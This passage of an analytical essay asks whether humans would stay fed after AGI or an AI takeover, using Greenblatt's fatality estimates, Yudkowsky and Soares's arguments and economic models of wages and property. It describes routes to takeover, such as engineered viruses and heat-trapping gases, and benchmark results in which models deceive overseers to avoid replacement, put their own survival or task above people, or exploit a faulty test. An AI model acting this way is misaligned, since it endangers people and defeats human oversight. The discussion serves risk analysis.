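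Finally, the ruler must be able to do without human guards and technicians. If he still needed 10,000 engineers to run his power stations and chip factories, he would have to feed them and probably their families. They could also refuse to work if he let their home towns starve. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar check from soldiers, who can turn against a government that harms the people they come from. The ruler's dependence on the engineers would protect the people they cared about, but it might not protect people in a distant province or another country.

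Neglect requires somewhat less control than the other two, because a technician who would sabotage a plan to starve a city might not notice that its clinics had lost their funding.

### If feeding people cost almost nothing

A ruler this rich could feed everyone for a tiny fraction of his income, so he would have no reason to let them starve, but he might have no reason to feed them either.

To see how much cheap food would help, suppose that keeping a person fed costs the ruler $f$ a year. In return he receives $b$ in taxes and work, and he avoids losses of $\ell$ that the person could cause if left hungry, for example by joining a revolt. He would also pay up to $g$ out of kindness, pride or habit. He feeds the person if

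$$b + \ell + g > f$$

Suppose food costs $1,000 a year, and an ordinary citizen brings in $4,000 and could cause $500 of expected trouble. The ruler then feeds her even if he cares nothing for her ($g$ is zero). If AI reduces both $b$ and $\ell$ to zero, her survival depends only on whether $g$ is greater than $f$. If AI also lowers $f$ to $10, a ruler who would give up $11 a year to keep her alive still feeds her, but she dies if he wouldn't give up anything.

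So the low cost of keeping people alive would protect them from a ruler who is selfish but not completely heartless, which probably describes most rulers. It wouldn't protect them from one who was wholly indifferent or wanted them gone. The cost $f$ also has to include the value of whatever else the ruler could do with the land and energy that people use. If he could earn $5,000 a year from the land that feeds one person, feeding her costs him far more than the $10 it takes to grow her rice.

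Other people could provide for the population if the ruler wouldn't. When Smith first wrote about robot armies, a reader of the economist Arnold Kling's blog objected that a handful of benevolent robot owners could make life fairly pleasant for most of humanity. This is a good answer to the worry about neglect, because an indifferent ruler has little reason to stop a charity from handing out food at its own expense. It fails if the ruler is starving people deliberately, since he would turn the charity away.

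Drago and Laine concede that abundance might keep people alive and comfortable after they had lost their power. But they argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that greed and competition have no natural stopping point, so nobody should trust such an arrangement to last. The worry about greed seems overstated when feeding people would cost so little, but the worry about duration is serious. If each new ruler independently had a 95% chance of continuing to feed people, the chance that ten in a row would do so is about 60%. A tradition of feeding people, or AI systems that later rulers couldn't easily reprogram, would improve those odds. Today people can sometimes remove a callous ruler before he does his greatest harm, but people who had lost their power would have to wait for him to die or change his mind.

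## The view that AI systems in power would let people die

People can hope to outlive a callous human ruler, but they might have no such hope after an AI takeover, because AI systems do not grow old and no person would still have the power to order that others be fed. People's survival would depend on the AI systems' goals and on whether living people interfered with those goals.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that if misaligned AI took over, he would expect about half of the people now alive to die, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. The notes are useful mainly because they break the question into parts, so a reader who disagrees can see which part to change.

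His definitions affect the totals. He doesn't count it as a takeover if AI systems gained their power by making and keeping deals with humans. He counts a person as dead if an AI system rewrites their mind without consent and turns them into someone very different, so a few of the people he counts as dead might still need food. Extinction means that the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years.

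### How people could die

AI systems might kill people in order to win power or keep it. If one had seized factories and data centres that several governments could still destroy with missiles, it might release an engineered virus before they decided to fire. Greenblatt thinks weaker AI would be more likely to kill on this scale, since much stronger AI could be confident of winning anyway. Failed attempts could also kill many people, and having more rogue systems would make it more likely that at least one would gain from mass death. However, an AI system might need human allies for a while. Leaving aside futures in which industrial expansion causes extinction, Greenblatt guesses that the seizure of power would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

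Human coups often kill surprisingly few people, and Greenblatt expects this to carry over to AI takeovers to some extent. A reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that people who stage coups want a population to rule over, and AI would not. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live on mineral wealth also need very few of their citizens. He added that AI could gain power slowly, and that killing people along the way would only provoke resistance.

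Industrial expansion is the cause of death closest to famine. AI systems in power might build factories, power plants and computing capacity as fast as they could. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone if the systems had no reason to keep people alive. The expansion might boil the oceans or strip the living world for energy and materials, and crops would fail long before either was complete. (A later section covers how much land and energy it would take.) The AI researcher Nate Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends.

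Finally, AI might want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them. People feature so heavily in its training that it might end up with a strange preference about them. Greenblatt thinks an AI system that reflected on its goals would probably end up caring about something less specific than what happens to the people alive now. He gives this cause an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of killing everyone.

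### Why slight concern might be enough

Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion would be far higher if AI systems had to give up a lot to spare people. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. AI systems that planned to spread to other galaxies would lose very little by waiting a month, which is about one part in 120 billion of ten billion years. Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually have. AI systems willing to give up even that much for people would usually spare them.

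Even if an AI system kept people alive, their lives might not be pleasant. It could let the oceans boil and house people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. (Greenblatt counts the scanning as death unless the person would accept it on reflection.) Preserving the whole planet would take more, though he thinks probably still less than a billionth. People in a shelter would depend on the AI system for all their food and would starve if it stopped feeding them.

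Greenblatt suggests two reasons AI might put slight weight on human survival. The first is that it might care a little about people. Humans put some weight on what other existing beings want, and he thinks developers would be reasonably likely to end up with AI that does the same, even if they trained it mainly to be commercially useful. A later section examines how far powerful people save lives when doing so takes little effort. The second reason is that someone else, such as aliens the AI met later, might offer it something in return for keeping people alive. He includes acausal trade here, meaning bargains between parties that cannot communicate but can predict each other's choices. This second reason seems much shakier, since nobody knows whether such parties exist or would want humans in particular kept alive.

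An AI that cared slightly about humans might still let them die if it were impatient, valuing this year's output so far above later output that even a month's delay seemed a large loss. Greenblatt thinks an impatient AI would be less likely to take over, because it would care less about power that arrived late and would have more reason to accept a deal from humans.

Several AI systems might also race one another without being able to coordinate. This seems the most serious exception, because sparing people would take a far larger share of a system's resources at the start of a race than in the long run. The Earth is a negligible part of a galaxy, but in the first year of the race it might be nearly everything the competitors had. A system that left the world's farmland alone could fall behind rivals that did not, and it might not survive long enough to make up the loss. The earlier calculation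 about generous owners, in which feeding people hardly held anyone back, assumed that food stayed cheap and that richer rivals could not seize other people's property, and neither assumption would be safe in such a race.

An AI system might also care slightly about keeping people alive but never act on it. Everyone at a large company might agree that a pigeon trapped in the warehouse should have water, yet nobody brings it any. Greenblatt observes that human organisations are very bad at tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He thinks AI systems running a vast industrial expansion might be better at them.

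### Adding up the estimate

Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that AI would care at least slightly about people, and about a 20% chance that this concern would fail to protect them for one of these reasons. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, so slight concern would protect people from industrial expansion in roughly 70% of takeovers. He raises this figure a little because AI might not want to expand quickly, and because he sees perhaps a 30% chance that it would care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on people. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion after a takeover kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

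To get the total chance of extinction, one adds the 15% from expansion, the 4% from AI that wants people dead, and about 4% from the seizure of power (5% of the remaining 85%). The sum is 23%, close to his own figure of about 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects an average of about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

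or about half. This is an average over very different futures, and Greenblatt is not predicting that half of humanity would survive in any one of them.

The result depends heavily on the 85%. One reader accepted the form of the argument but put the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. If 15% replaces 85% in the multiplication, slight concern would protect people in only about one takeover in eight.

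### The case that AI would not care

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky give reasons for a low number. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) soon and by present methods would almost certainly end in human extinction.

Yudkowsky had already made part of the case in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He was answering people who thought AI would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. If AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, the same fraction of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would say no unless he had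 some wish to give it.

The comparison is partly fair, because plentiful food would not save people from a wholly indifferent AI any more than from a wholly indifferent ruler. But Yudkowsky says he rejects only the idea that plentiful resources would protect people by themselves. He agrees with Greenblatt that AI could keep people alive with a tiny share of the available resources if it wanted to. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky and Greenblatt disagree about how likely AI is to want to keep people alive.

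People could not count on buying their sunlight either. Economists' argument that even a superior competitor gains from trade assumes that the weaker side keeps its land and survives. Suppose the sunlight on a field lets a family do work worth $1,000 a year to an AI system, but the system could use the same light to make goods worth $10,000. The system would gain more by taking the field than by trading with the family.

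Yudkowsky expects AI to take all the sunlight instead of settling for a modest amount because companies train AI to solve hard problems, and that training rewards persistence. In one security test, OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a piece of software and steal secret text, but a fault in the test had kept the software from starting. The model found another fault, used it to start the software, and had the software print the text. Yudkowsky adds that if a company built a lazier system that ran off to the woods with one solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. This is good evidence that AI pursues its goals persistently, but it doesn't show that those goals would disregard people.

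In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the hope that AI would care slightly about humans. They doubt that AI would form a preference from every idea it met in training, a tendency they suspect is peculiar to humans. Even if it did, its preferences would affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, and AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to alter them first. A vague preference for giving free people what they want could also have almost any result. AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or decide that worms are people and build a paradise for them.

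They don't expect the AI's other interests to save anyone either. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from the same supplement, criticises the idea that an AI with artistic tastes would keep humans around to make art. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that curiosity would not help much more, because for almost any set of values the most fascinating minds to study would not be human.

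Much of this concerns whether people would have a good future, which is much harder to secure than food. Several of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples are bad outcomes but not famines, because people go on living. AI builds them a small habitable world and indulges their cruelty as well as their kindness, or holds them to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a similar result, in which AI cares slightly about human welfare, so it keeps people alive but never gives them back their power. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small enclosed habitat of happy people is unlikely. But their argument against it is weaker than their argument against a wonderful future, because AI could get a lot wrong about people and still feed them.

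Readers raised a more troublesome objection in the comments on Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Suppose an AI prefers that people survive, but values having one more galaxy above that. If sparing people meant giving up a galaxy, it would choose the galaxy, even though that was only a billionth of what it could reach. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

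Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, a willingness to give up a billionth of whatever one has. He thinks this is fairly natural, since even people who care a lot about maximising the good probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critics doubt that training would produce this concern in AI, and neither side has much evidence. Greenblatt later became somewhat more pessimistic. He gave about a 35% chance that AI would care enough about people to spend even one part in 10 billion of its resources on them, not counting anything it might do for trade. He also raised his estimates of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, to about 35%, and of the chance of something effectively like extinction, to about 25%.

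*Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a blog post on the book, accepts that there is a significant chance of extinction but not that extinction is nearly certain, partly because people might design superintelligent AI to be humble and cautious. Such a design could prevent a takeover, but the possibility is much less reassuring for people living under AI that has already taken over, since that AI was presumably neither humble nor cautious.

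### Few deaths or nearly everyone

An average of 50% could come from many futures in which about half of humanity dies. John Clark Levin, who has responded to Greenblatt's estimate, thinks such futures are rare. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction in zoo-like conditions, and an 8% chance of anything in between. If AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die. One can reproduce that number by treating the 29% and the 8% as the takeovers, and assuming that half of all people die in the in-between cases:

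$$\frac{29 + 0.5 \times 8}{29 + 8} \approx 0.89$$

On this reading, nearly all the futures with few deaths are ones in which AI never takes over.

Levin gives several reasons for expecting so little in between. People who could see that the oceans were going to boil would fight desperately, and AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down until something overwhelms them, and then deaths can rise very fast. AI that could kill half of humanity would probably soon be able to kill everyone many times over. He compares this to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board. He also doubts that AI would weigh downsides as calmly as Greenblatt's argument requires, because current systems that defy people often seem to be acting out a deluded or malicious character.

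The point about fighting back assumes that people still have leverage. If they had lost it gradually, during years of plenty, their resistance might be too weak for AI to bother exterminating them. The comparison with airliners is also doubtful, because passengers are all in the same crash, while people live on every continent. A family with a remote farm might survive something that killed a city.

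Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, thinks AI would find it very hard to cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he describes investigating with two colleagues whether AI could kill every human if it tried. Detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably not be enough. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of engineered diseases might kill close to 100%, but AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. AI could also release a few hundred million tonnes of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, which might leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team concluded that AI would need to aim at extinction, control the key physical systems, persuade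 people to help it and hide its actions for long enough, and keep running without humans.

This is reassuring about AI that is still trying to take over, but much less so about AI that has succeeded, which would already control the factories and have nobody left to hide from. Such AI might also cause extinction without aiming to. Vermeer says that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, but they do not include an industrial expansion that destroys farmland as a side effect. Even short of extinction, a disease that left 800,000 survivors would kill nearly eight billion people.

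Surveys of experts provide little evidence for or against this view, because they often ask about extinction and disempowerment in a single question. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, or 10% when the question specified that humans had been unable to control the AI. A researcher who expected everyone to live comfortably under AI rule could give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die. Forecasters who estimate the chance of extinction alone often put it between 0 and 10% by 2100, according to Vermeer. None of these figures assumes that a takeover has happened, so they are not comparable with Greenblatt's 25%.

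### How current models treat human lives

Researchers have tested what AI models do when human safety conflicts with some other goal. The models in these tests have no real power, and developers may train later systems quite differently, so the results cannot show how AI would behave after a takeover. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people, that someone who has never tried to rule the universe may just never have had the chance. The tests can still show whether today's models reliably act to protect people.

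*ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 interactive stories in which a model reads about a situation, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. In some, the model can save people only by destroying itself, for example by diverting power to stop an explosion in a plant where people are working. In others, its task requires resources that people also need, as when it must supply electricity to industry while homes face life-threatening shortages. In the rest, it can deceive its human overseers to avoid being replaced. The researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether each model consistently put people first, and its verdicts matched human ones in 89 of 100 sampled cases.

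The table shows results for the version in which models also saw video of the scene. The last column comes from a further test. In cases where a model had sacrificed itself to save people, the researchers kept increasing the pressure on it to change its decision.

| Model | Put people before its own survival | Put people before its task | Stayed honest at risk to itself | Went back on saving people |
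|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 81% | 62% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 70% | 44% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 53% | 12% | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 86% | 72% | 19% | 7% |

The models put people first more often when they only had to answer a single question about a conflict like these. GPT-5 did so in 85% of the single questions and 70% of the text-only stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 85% of the questions and 47% of the stories.

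The stories about scarce resources most closely resemble industrial expansion, and even there the best model in the table failed people about one time in five. But this is weak evidence against AI systems having slight concern for people. The models had to give up their task or their existence, which is far more than a billionth of their resources, and a model that refused might still make a tiny sacrifice. The reversals are more worrying, because people living under AI would need its concern to last for as long as they lived.

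*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested how models act as managers. A model running a farm, for example, might have to choose between meeting its crop yield target, which would cause minor injuries to some workers, and protecting the workers but missing the target. None of the harms was fatal. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harming people in 96% of cases and GPT-5 in 87–89%, compared with 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 44% for GPT-4o and 7% for the small model Qwen3-8B. Models' judgements of which option was harmful agreed with people's, so the low scores did not come from failing to notice the harm. Adding an instruction that stressed the importance of the goal lowered some models' scores by more than ten percentage points.

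The high scores are less reassuring than they look. Simhi and colleagues also wrote cases that put only cheap, replaceable property such as furniture at risk, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted that risk to reach its goal in just 13% of them. It may have learned to avoid any option that sounds harmful, whether or not people would suffer. Yudkowsky and Soares warn of this kind of possibility when they say that AI could act nicely 95% of the time for reasons that would not protect anyone later.

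How much a model values lives also depends on what it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models. They posed some choices as bare questions and others as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. From some of these choices they worked out how models traded one outcome against another, such as how many lives in one region counted as much as one life elsewhere. The broad order of priorities held steady, but the exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 between settings. A model that treated ten lives as equal to one in a news article might treat four or twenty-five as equal to one in a school essay. Running the world's farms and power stations, with nobody able to object, would be a far bigger change of setting than switching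 from an article to an essay.

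## The views that people would still be fed

Some writers expect people to eat even after AI has made their work worthless, partly because people who owned enough to live on would not depend on the goodwill of a ruler or an AI system, as long as the law still protected their property. Others point out that food would be very cheap in an enormously rich economy, or doubt that people would lose so much power.

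### Living on property

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett guesses that there is a two-in-three chance that AGI will do this within a hundred years. (A later section examines his model.) But he is broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live comfortably on investments, welfare payments and charity. He thinks the last two are especially promising if AI systems reliably support human well-being.

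In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel explain why investments might pay so well. At present, each extra tool or machine earns its owner less than the last unless there are more workers to use it, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. If robots could do all the work, owners could keep adding factories without more workers, and their returns wouldn't collapse. In rich countries, owners of capital have historically received 20–40% of income. Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100%, with yearly returns probably many times higher than 5%.

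Their argument is about inequality, but it suggests that people might need little property to feed themselves. Someone who spends $1,500 a year on food could pay for it with $30,000 invested at a 5% return, or $5,000 at 30%.

People could live this way even if AI systems came to own most of the economy. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren Millidge argues that some of the new wealth would go to AI systems because human investors wouldn't understand the fastest-growing businesses well enough to capture all the gains. He thinks almost everyone might still live in abundance while the human share shrinks towards zero, but he warns that AI systems could price people out of energy and other key resources.

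### People who own very little

This is much less comforting for people who start with almost nothing. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the poorer half of the world's population owns 2% of global wealth, and the richest tenth owns three-quarters. The average holding in the poorer half is about €6,500 ($7,550), according to Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025).

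At a 30% return, $7,550 would bring in about $2,300 a year, enough to cover the $1,500 food bill. But $7,550 is an average, and many people own far less. Most of them also own assets that are unlikely to earn that return. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mainly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots, computers or energy. That half owns about 1% of publicly traded shares. A quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Some of the best returns might also come from private companies, which small investors mostly can't buy into.

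People in poor countries would be even worse off. These countries have been catching up with rich ones because they have plenty of workers, who become much more productive with modern equipment. They would lose that advantage if robots could do the work. Some poor countries have valuable minerals or oil, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries (about half of South Africa's, for example).

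Small owners could also lose what they had by spending it. Today, a family that sells its shares to get through a bad year can rebuild its savings by working. If wages were close to zero, it couldn't, and the children would inherit nothing to live on. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital.

Anyone without property would need transfers. Trammell and Patel think these should become easier to finance while democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to get them to work hard. The main obstacle is that investors can move their money. Suppose someone has equal investments in two countries. When one raises its taxes, she puts all her new investment in the other. At a 5% return, it takes her about a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country, but at a 100% return it takes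 a year or less.

Landowners can't move their land, so a government could tax land instead. Trammell and Patel consider taxes on natural resources inadequate for limiting inequality, since they could raise at most about 5% of income. But in an economy a hundred times larger than today's, a 1% tax on natural-resource income could pay to feed everyone, assuming as before that this takes 5% of today's output. That's a strong reply to the claim that the money would move abroad, although a government would still have to want to feed people, and some countries have few resources to tax.

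### Would AI systems respect human property?

Barnett admits that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. One reader of Millidge's essay noted that the heirs of Europe's nobles are still rich on average. Another answered that people notice the royal families who kept their fortunes and forget the many who lost theirs to conquest, land reform or revolution.

The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to think AI systems would leave human property alone. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares living among far more capable AI to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree doesn't need the locals to share her values or want her skills, as long as they obey the law and don't rob her. He thinks that if the law that protected people also kept the peace among AI systems, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" in a vast, rich economy.

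*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why powerful AI systems might obey a law protecting human property. If some of a thousand roughly equally powerful AI systems wanted to seize all human farmland, they would have to recruit a majority, and any system they approached could report them to the rest, who would punish them. If they succeeded, they would also have shown that a majority could rob a minority, and each of them might be in the next minority. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, adds that AI systems afraid of being robbed would stop working and investing, so the thieves would find little to buy with what they had stolen.

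This argument requires AI systems to own property. But if they could, people presumably wouldn't own the AI systems, as the host pointed out when he interviewed Assadi for AXRP's episode *48* (2026). People would then have to support themselves from land and shares in companies.

The biggest weakness is that the robbers might have no reason to fear being next. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a minority is in most danger when an obvious line separates it from everyone else, because the others can expect the robbery to stop there. Few lines are more obvious than the one between humans and AI. The essay suggests blurring that line with many different kinds of robots and human-machine combinations, and warns against giving AI systems a separate legal code. Hanson makes a similar recommendation in *Chalmers Reply #2*.

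In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems could easily respect one another's property and ignore ours. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't worry that he will rob his neighbours. AI systems might also be able to inspect one another's minds to check that the others meant to rob only humans. If a single AI system dominated the world, it would need no law to protect it from rivals.

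The comparison with hens is a little unfair because people, unlike hens, could own companies together with AI systems during a transition. Taking the human shares could then disrupt contracts that the AI systems relied on. But AI systems could gradually separate their affairs from ours, which would weaken this protection. Hanson's argument therefore seems a better explanation of why people might keep their property for some decades than of why they would keep it forever.

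Even perfectly stable property law would protect only people who own property. The AI police who guarded a pensioner's shares would also guard a grain warehouse against people with no property.

### When food is a trivial expense

Someone could give food to people without property, and in a rich enough economy this would take only a tiny share of output. Figures from the World Inequality Lab imply that development aid is now about a third of 1% of world output. If donors gave the same fraction in an economy a hundred times larger, they would give an amount equal to about a third of today's world output, which is more than six times the assumed cost of feeding everyone.

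However, even now, cheap food doesn't reach everyone. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* notes that around 20% of people in Africa are undernourished and that 78% can't afford a healthy diet, although the world could easily afford to feed them. It also warns that rich countries might share their gains from AI only with their own citizens.

The claim also assumes that food would not become much more expensive. Trammell and Patel offer some reassurance, since natural resources account for a much smaller share of income than they did in the distant past, and that share shows few signs of rising again. So far, growth has not made land and minerals the main constraint on production.

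But a constant share of income can hide a steep rise in price. Suppose rent for land makes up a fifth of the cost of growing wheat. The economy grows a hundredfold and farmland goes on earning the same share of total income. There is no more farmland than before, so the rent on each hectare also rises a hundredfold. If yields and other costs stay the same, the price of wheat is multiplied by

$$0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 = 20.8$$

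Spending on food would still fall from 5% of society's output to about 1%, so a government or charity whose budget had grown with the economy could easily pay for it. But food would be unaffordable for someone still living on $2,000 a year, whose food bill would have risen from $1,500 to $31,200.

Better farming methods could reduce this effect by growing more food on each hectare, and farmland might earn a falling share of income if most of the growth happened elsewhere. But Barnett describes a more distant future in which a huge population of AI systems bids for land to run computers on. Trammell and Patel expect that natural resources will eventually earn nearly all income if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, though they think that could be a long way off. The case for trivially cheap food is therefore strongest for the early decades of growth.

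### How much power people would lose

According to the arguments about property and cheap food, people would still be fed after losing their power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that people would lose it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal despite their enormous effects. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations adopting those products. In safety-critical work, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what AI can technically do. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay to students, summarises their view as being that existing institutions are enough to keep humans in control.

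If they are right, people would keep staffing armies, ministries and power stations for decades, and could use the leverage this gave them to secure pensions or protect farmland.

How people use AI at work in late 2026 only partly supports this. At the leading AI companies, AI has taken over much of the programming within a few years, which is hard to reconcile with slow change everywhere. Most other businesses have changed far less, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But programming is unusually easy to automate, because programmers can test the results quickly and few rules restrict who may write code. Rapid change there is weak evidence that governments will soon replace police officers or the engineers who run the grid. Armies may be an exception, since war gives them a strong reason to adopt new weapons quickly.

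Narayanan and Kapoor have warned against reading too much into any one product. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had moved people towards their view. The same caution should apply when a new model is impressive. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay has stayed popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well be so, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

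The larger problem is that slow change may only postpone the loss of power. People would have decades to secure their food supply, but they might not bother while life was getting better.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would resist disempowerment. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe almost without opposition. In their account, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and he thinks they leave out how people's reactions could slow or reverse the process. Workers who lost their jobs might form a movement against AI, while people whose livelihoods depended on AI might organise to defend it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened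 workers are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of social security and workers' rights, the Chinese Communist Party can tightly control how companies deploy AI, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Early decisions can be hard to reverse, like the track width that Britain's parliament chose in 1846 to settle a dispute between railway companies. An early law that gave everyone a share of AI profits might last in the same way, but so might a bad law.

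Differences between countries are a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be global and permanent. If people kept their power in even a few large countries, those countries could send food to the others or take in refugees. But Trammell and Patel point out that the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and be able to threaten it, so these differences might not last.

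Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power for decades or even permanently. Resistance could also cause hunger, since a civil war over AI might close ports and destroy crops in a country that would otherwise have fed everyone. So if Jedlička is right, a slow slide into powerlessness is less likely, but famine is not much less likely.

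Trammell and Patel suggest another kind of leverage. People whose work was no longer needed might still be able to do damage, for example with engineered viruses, and could use that threat to demand a say in how society shares its resources. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in the comments that such weapons mostly endanger other people and do little harm to a state that runs on machines. If they did threaten the state, it would have a reason to keep the human population small or confined. This reply seems right. A threat might win people food from a ruler who had no better way of dealing with them, but it could also give an otherwise indifferent ruler a motive to kill them.

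### Which claims could stand alone

If people kept their political power, that alone would probably prevent famine in any country rich enough to feed them, because they could make the government tax landowners, protect farms or hand out food. It would do less for people in a poor country, because they have leverage only over their own government, and Malawi's government, for example, can't tax a data centre in Texas.

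Property could be enough to feed people who owned part of the growing economy, provided that the law still protected their ownership and food prices didn't rise faster than their returns. Most of the poorer half of the world would also need transfers, which would depend on someone's generosity or on people keeping enough power to demand them.

Cheap food can't prevent famine alone, since someone has to pay for it and let it reach people. But if feeding everyone cost 0.05% of output, a single country or a few rich donors could pay for it, even if everyone else with money was indifferent. A steep rise in food prices would be particularly dangerous because it would both hurt small owners and make it more expensive for donors to feed people.

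## Could people still pay for food?

People who own little would mostly still have to buy food with their wages. By Sen's formula, how much food they could buy depends on how much work they can sell, what it pays and what food costs. AGI could change all three. Economists who have modelled the change disagree about whether wages would rise or fall, largely because they make different assumptions about how closely machines can replace people, how fast the machines multiply and whether something the machines need, such as land, stays scarce.

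### Falling wages and rising rents

Matthew Barnett's model for Epoch AI is a textbook equation in which AI counts as labour. Total output $Y$ is

$$Y = A L^a K^b W^c$$

where $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as machines and buildings, $W$ is land and $A$ stands for technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. Since AGI can do every job, a million new AI workers affect wages just as a million new people would. Investors can add AI workers and machines, but they can't add land.

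Barnett doesn't choose values for the exponents, so this example uses $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.1$. Workers then receive 60% of income, owners of capital 30% and landowners 10%. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold and technology doesn't change, output grows by a factor of $1000^{0.9}$, or about 500. Workers still receive 60% of output, but there are a thousand times as many of them, nearly all AI systems, so each earns about half as much as before. Landowners still receive 10%, and the amount of land hasn't changed, so rents rise about 500-fold.

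Better technology could make up for the lower wage. If $A$ doubled, wages would return to where they started, but rents would double too, to about 1,000 times their old level. The amount of land that a wage can rent is

$$\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{rent}} = \frac{a}{c} \times \frac{W}{L}$$

and $A$ does not appear in it. A thousandfold increase in labour makes this amount a thousand times smaller, whatever happens to technology.

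Suppose, using invented prices, that a worker earns $30,000 a year and farmland rents for $300 a hectare, so her wage could rent 100 hectares. After the expansion, she earns $15,000 and farmland rents for $150,000 a hectare, so her wage could rent only a tenth of a hectare. The world now uses about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person, so she couldn't rent enough land to feed even herself by today's methods. A labourer who earns $1,000 where land rents for $100 a hectare could rent only ten hectares to begin with, and his wage would rent just a fifth of a hectare once labour had grown fiftyfold.

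This would be less dangerous if food took much less land to produce. Barnett's economy makes a single product, so food has no separate price, and the worker has lost only half her income measured in that product. She goes hungry if growing food still requires land that other uses have made expensive. If greenhouses or tanks of microbes produced ten times as much food per hectare, the land needed for her food would cost $3,000 a year. She could pay that out of her $15,000 income if the buildings and energy were cheap.

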